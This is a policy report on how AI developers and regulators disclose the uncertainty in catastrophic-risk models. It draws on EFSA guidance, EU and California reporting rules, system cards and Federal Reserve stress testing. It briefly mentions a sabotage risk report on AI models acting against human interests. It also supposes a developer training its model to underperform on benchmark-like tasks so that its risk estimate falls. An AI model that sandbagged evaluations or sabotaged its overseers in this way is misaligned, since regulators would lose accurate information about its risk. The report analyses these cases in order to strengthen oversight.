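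The burden of proof could also depend on whether anyone can undo the decision. A developer that offers an AI model only through its own servers can cut off access if the risk model turns out to be wrong. Once it publishes the AI model's parameters for anyone to download, it cannot get them back. That is a good reason to require more proof from the developer before publication.

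## Disclosing what the risk model cannot tell

Whoever has the burden of proof, the people who decide on a release can weigh only the doubts they know about. The developer knows best which assumptions its analysts tested and which they guessed. A disclosure is useful if a reader who disagrees with one of those assumptions can work out what follows for the decision. It should therefore state:

- the question the analysts built the risk model to answer
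- the result, and the conditions under which it holds
- the untested assumptions, and which way the result is wrong if they fail
- anything the analysts left out of the number
- who checked the risk model, and what they were able to see
- the findings that would reverse the conclusion

An assumption register contains much of this, but it may have hundreds of entries, so the disclosure must highlight the few that could change the decision.

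### Two disclosures for the cyberattack example

The developer in the invented example could describe its assessment like this:

> We assessed the risk of a major cyberattack with state-of-the-art methods and consulted outside experts. We estimate the yearly probability at 1 in 10,000, well below the tolerance of 1 in 1,000. As with any such estimate, some uncertainty remains, and we will continue to monitor the risk.

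It could also write this:

| Item | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Question | How likely is it that people using our AI model as we offer it will cause a cyberattack costing over $1 billion within a year? We built the risk model to compare the answer with a tolerance of 1 in 1,000. It is not precise enough for pricing insurance. |
| Result | 1 in 10,000 a year, if attackers make about ten serious attempts and success at one step does not make success at the next more likely. |
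| Untested assumption | We measured each step separately and never checked whether the same attackers succeed at all of them. If they do, our estimate is too low, by up to a factor of 100. |
| Left out | Stolen copies of the AI model, and AI agents that attack without direction. Including them would raise the estimate. We have not put a probability on either. |
| Checks | Two outside reviewers spent three weeks on the calculation. They saw every input but not our usage logs. One of them believes the steps are linked. |
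| What would reverse the conclusion | Success at each step making success at the next about 3.2 times as likely, or a yearly risk of 9 in 10,000 from the pathways we left out. One complete success in 200 full-length exercises would make us reopen the assessment. |

Both versions give the same number and include a statement of uncertainty. The first is weak because almost no later event could show it to be wrong. "Some uncertainty remains" would be true whether the estimate was exactly right or a hundred times too low.

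The second version lets a reader recalculate the risk. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the steps are fully linked can work out 0.9 × 1/10,000 + 0.1 × 1/100, which is about 1.1 in 1,000, just over the tolerance. A reader of the first version would not know to do this calculation. The second version also gives the regulator a reviewer to question.

A disclosure is more useful when it lists the risk model's limitations in order of how much they could change the result. If a developer instead listed forty limitations in equal detail, readers could easily miss the one that might raise the estimate a hundredfold.

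### EFSA's rules for what the number leaves out

EFSA also has rules for reporting uncertainties that its assessors' overall judgement does not cover. Under *Reporting uncertainty analysis*, the assessors explain where each unquantified uncertainty arises, what causes it, how it affects the assessment, why it is hard to quantify, what they assumed about it and what could reduce it. They may not say how large its effect is or use any word that implies a size or likelihood.

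This ban applies even though readers most want to know the size of the effect, because an assessor who calls an unquantified risk "minor" has judged its probability without supporting that judgement. In the earlier example, a panel put the yearly risk at 7 in 10,000 without counting undirected attacks by AI agents. If it had added that the risk from such attacks was "limited", readers would have concluded that the AI model passed. But the panel had no basis for saying that the missing risk was smaller than the 3 in 10,000 that remained below the limit.

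In the second disclosure, the developer avoids this problem by stating how large the missing risk would have to be to matter. The developer can calculate that figure, 9 in 10,000, from the tolerance and the estimate alone, without claiming to know how likely such attacks are.

EFSA's rules are lighter for standardised assessments, which it uses mostly for regulated products. In these, assessors may report that they followed the standard procedure, looked for unusual uncertainties and found none. An AI developer could not fairly do the same, because AI risk modelling has no agreed standard procedure whose ordinary uncertainties people already understand.

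EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) lists eight ways an assessment can express uncertainty, including several kinds of probability, an inconclusive result and no expression at all. A probability can also be conditional, as the panel's was. The table states the conclusion of the cyberattack example in four forms, using the panel's figures.

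| Form of conclusion | Wording in the cyberattack example |
|---|---|
| Unqualified | The AI model meets the tolerance. |
| With a probability or range | There is an 85–95% probability that the AI model meets the tolerance. |
| Conditional | There is an 85–95% probability that the AI model meets the tolerance, if AI agents do not attack without direction. We do not know how likely they are to do so. |
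| Inconclusive | We cannot say whether the AI model meets the tolerance. |

The answer is a range because the panel assigned a 10% probability to a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000, which could be above or below the tolerance.

Some laws and officials require a plain yes or no. Benford and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on what would justify each answer. If the regulator had announced that "meets the tolerance" means a probability of at least 80%, the panel could say yes to the question it had quantified, but not if the standard were 99%. An unqualified yes would still omit the condition about AI agents, so the panel should give one only if the regulator had openly agreed to deal with that pathway separately.

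Readers can easily mistake an inconclusive result for good news, because "we could not show that the risk is too high" sounds like "the risk is not too high". A developer that must prove its AI model safe also has a strong reason not to report an inconclusive result.

### How readers respond to stated uncertainty

Organisations sometimes hide their doubts because they fear losing the public's trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether disclosing uncertainty affects trust in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website, participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some saw the figure alone, some saw it with a numerical range, and some saw it with a statement that it was uncertain.

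People noticed the uncertainty, but it reduced their trust in the numbers and the source only slightly, and mostly when it was expressed in words. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same in an international experiment on Covid-19 statistics with more than 10,000 people. A numerical range slightly lowered trust in the figure but did not affect trust in its source.

These results favour ranges over phrases such as "some uncertainty remains". They are weaker evidence for AI risk, because an official unemployment figure might be off by a few per cent, while the estimate in the cyberattack example might be a hundred times too low. Trust is also only part of what matters, because a reader who trusts a fragile estimate just as much after seeing its limits may not have understood them.

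EFSA ran its own focus group in 2016 and an online survey in several languages in 2017, both of which Hart and colleagues consider useful but limited. None of the academic papers they selected dealt with unqualified or inconclusive conclusions, so EFSA's advice on those two forms rests largely on judgement. Hart and colleagues call for research, with officials among the participants, on whether different ways of expressing uncertainty lead people to different decisions. An AI regulator could run a small version by giving the two disclosures above to separate groups of its staff and comparing their decisions.

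EFSA also writes for three levels of reader. Its scientists write the technical version, and its communications staff write simpler ones for informed readers and for the general public. Only about a tenth of its more than 500 assessments and reports a year get these simpler versions. Conditions can easily disappear as a text gets shorter, so EFSA requires even the executive summary to describe briefly what the assessors left unquantified. For the cyberattack example, a short version could be "1 in 10,000 a year, not counting stolen copies of the AI model or AI agents acting on their own".

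### What companies have to report and publish

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs the code of practice sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report for each of its most capable AI models. Besides the safety margins and the conditions under which the case for release would fail, the report has to contain:

- the results of the risk modelling and the risk estimates, with a justification
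- the company's uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the AI model and build it into other systems
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers have brought out the AI model's full abilities
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- the limitations of each safeguard
- any available reports by outside evaluators, or a justification for not having used any

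The random samples are a useful check because a company that chose its own examples could leave out the embarrassing ones. The AI Office can ask for more.

This list covers most of the strong disclosure. The clearest gap is in assumptions about the risk model's structure. The Code specifically mentions assumptions about how people will use the AI model, but not, for example, the assumption that an attack's steps are independent. The AI Office could still argue that companies have to state such assumptions, since the report must include any information relevant to understanding the results. The list doesn't require companies to say in which direction an assumption would bias the estimate.

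Companies also have to keep the report current. A near miss, a material change in the AI model's abilities or a better testing method can each require an update. Companies must update the reports for their most capable AI models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The AI Office sees the whole report except what national security law requires the company to remove.

The public may see very little of this. Companies publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove anything that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but it can omit the assumptions and the conditions under which the case for release would fail.

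California relies more on publication. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its safety framework and, when it releases a new AI model, a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risks from its internal use of AI models, normally every three months. If it redacts a published document, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the full version for five years.

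New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern, with a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The weak disclosure above might not break that rule, because each of its sentences could be true. So Californians are likely to learn what an assessment concluded, but the AI Office in Brussels is more likely than they are to learn why that conclusion might be wrong.

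### What developers have disclosed

In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* of February 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that this AI model had reached its "High" level of cyber ability, but could not rule this out. OpenAI therefore treated the AI model as if it had reached that level and added the corresponding safeguards. The uncertainty changed the decision because OpenAI's rules already linked the level to particular safeguards.

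Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also disclosed that the AI model had done so well on Anthropic's cyber tests that they could no longer track further progress. But Anthropic's safety policy set no formal threshold for cyber abilities, so no rule specified what Anthropic should do once the tests stopped working. Anthropic released the AI model with additional monitoring for cyber misuse. That may have been enough, but readers could not check it against a standard set beforehand.

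A third document, Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), comes closer to a full account of one risk: that Anthropic's own AI models might act against human interests in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". An internal team and METR, an independent evaluator, each reviewed the argument, and Anthropic published both reviews. The reviewers agreed with the overall conclusion but doubted some of the reasoning and evidence. Their reviews could not have affected the models' release, because Anthropic had written the report as practice and the models were already in use.

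Readers can interpret "very low" in that conclusion differently, which is why EFSA prefers numbers. One reader might take it to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000. With a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, they could both accept the conclusion but disagree about whether the AI model should pass. None of the three documents gives a probability that its own risk model is inadequate.

### Who should see the details

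Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe favoured tiered disclosure. Developers would share the broad findings of a risk model widely but give detailed scenarios and input values only to trusted technical bodies. How much each body could see might depend on its legal role and security clearance. The reason is the same as in software security, where publishing a flaw helps defenders repair it but also reveals it to attackers.

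The participants thought that the structure of a risk model may often be more useful to others than its exact input values, which can be more sensitive and apply to fewer situations. The cyberattack example supports this view. A critic who knows only that the developer multiplied three separately measured probabilities can already ask whether the steps are linked. That is the most damaging question about this risk model, and it doesn't help attackers. But criminals could use a table showing which company's security software the AI model defeats most often to decide where to start.

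The best argument for publishing more than this comes from the history of particle colliders. Adrian Kent found faults in the safety arguments for the collider at Brookhaven, and Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a bias in them. Nobody had appointed them as reviewers, and they could find these problems because the arguments were public. A regulator that shows a risk model only to approved reviewers loses critics it would not have thought to approve. The EU's Code also allows a company to remove passages either to protect the public or to protect itself, and outsiders cannot tell which reason applied.

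The two positions are compatible for much of a disclosure. All six rows of the second disclosure could be public, because none of them contains instructions for an attack. The regulator and its evaluators could examine the withheld input values and state publicly whether they support the conclusion. The positions conflict when a risk model's structure is itself dangerous, for instance when its main finding is a newly identified pathway to a biological weapon.

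Companies also have a legal reason to keep quiet. Suppose one of the developer's 200 full-length exercises succeeds completely. If the developer reports this before it has a remedy and an attack follows, the report becomes evidence that it knew of the risk. Workshop participants suggested safe harbours, legal protections for those who disclose a risk in good faith. They also pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began because companies were reluctant to give safety data directly to their regulator. In the EU, the Code's recitals already say that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

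A safe harbour that covered the attack as well as the report would protect too much, because a developer could disclose a serious flaw, release the AI model anyway and escape liability. A narrower version would stop people from using the report against the developer but leave the developer liable for what it did afterwards.

### The Federal Reserve publishes its stress-test models

Another objection to openness is that companies will game any test if they know how it works. The Federal Reserve is now running something close to an experiment on this. Each year it estimates how much large American banks would lose in a hypothetical recession, and uses the result to help set how much capital each bank must hold. It long kept the full details of its models secret, and in December 2024 banking groups sued to get more information and a say in the rules.

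In October 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the equations, variables and assumptions of its stress test models, with the reasons for them, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. The Fed would also ask for public comment each year on the test's scenarios and on any material change to the models.

Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve Board member, voted against the plan. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), Barr predicts that banks will move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate, and will temporarily adjust their accounts to look safer on the day of the test. If many banks choose the same assets, the system becomes more fragile. Banks may also copy the published models and neglect their own, which would leave fewer independent views of the risk. Barr notes that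 the proposal accepted that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much.

Supporters of disclosure reply that if banks get better results from it without becoming safer, the models must have material weaknesses, and the remedy is to repair them, according to a statement from the House Financial Services Committee. That is true, but every risk model has weaknesses, and publication shows everyone where they are. Whether publication makes the test better or worse depends on whether the regulator can repair faults faster than banks can exploit them.

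Barr doubts it can, because each material change must now go through public comment. He cites the outdated stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as a precedent, according to American Banker's *Fed's Barr "worried" about stress test changes for big banks*.

Comments may also make the test more lenient, because banks have reason to object only to assumptions that overstate their losses. The test could therefore weaken year by year even if the regulator answers each objection fairly. Barr calculated that the proposed changes to three groups of models would have raised projected capital in the 2024 or 2025 tests by about $115 billion. The Federal Reserve expected changes to its model of bank income to offset most of this increase, but Barr doubted that the offset would last. The $115 billion results from the regulator's own changes, so it is not a measure of gaming.

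The board approved the final rules for the plan by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The rules will also average each bank's results over two years, starting in 2028 so that the average includes only results from models that have been open to public comment. The Federal Reserve expects this to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

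Nobody yet knows how much banks will game the published models. In February, the Federal Reserve (2026) decided to keep existing capital requirements until 2027, when it could use models that reflected public comments. The 2026 test therefore did not set new requirements, and banks had little to gain from gaming its results. From 2027, researchers can check whether banks are moving into assets for which the published models predict smaller losses than the banks' own models do.

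Some evidence already supports the worry about delay. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026), Barr objected that the decision left requirements at outdated levels when a new test could have reflected the banks' current risks. This delay may happen only once, as a result of changing the system. But even a one-year delay would matter more for AI risk models, because AI systems change faster than banks do.

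An AI regulator that published its test could face the same gaming. Suppose its risk model estimated the chance of a shutdown in proportion to the score on one benchmark. A developer could train its AI model to do badly on tasks that look like that benchmark. Halving the score would halve the estimate, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, but attackers who worded their requests differently would still get as much help as before. The regulator could publish its method and past tests but keep the next set of tasks secret.

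This objection to publication is much weaker when the risk model is the developer's own. The Federal Reserve kept its own models from the banks, but an AI developer usually writes the risk model for its product and already knows where it is weak. Publication would give everyone else that knowledge. The regulator could guard against one-sided comments with a rule that any company calling an assumption too cautious must also name one that makes the estimate too low. In the cyberattack example, the developer could argue that companies' defences will improve, but it would also have to disclose that it never tested whether the steps are linked.
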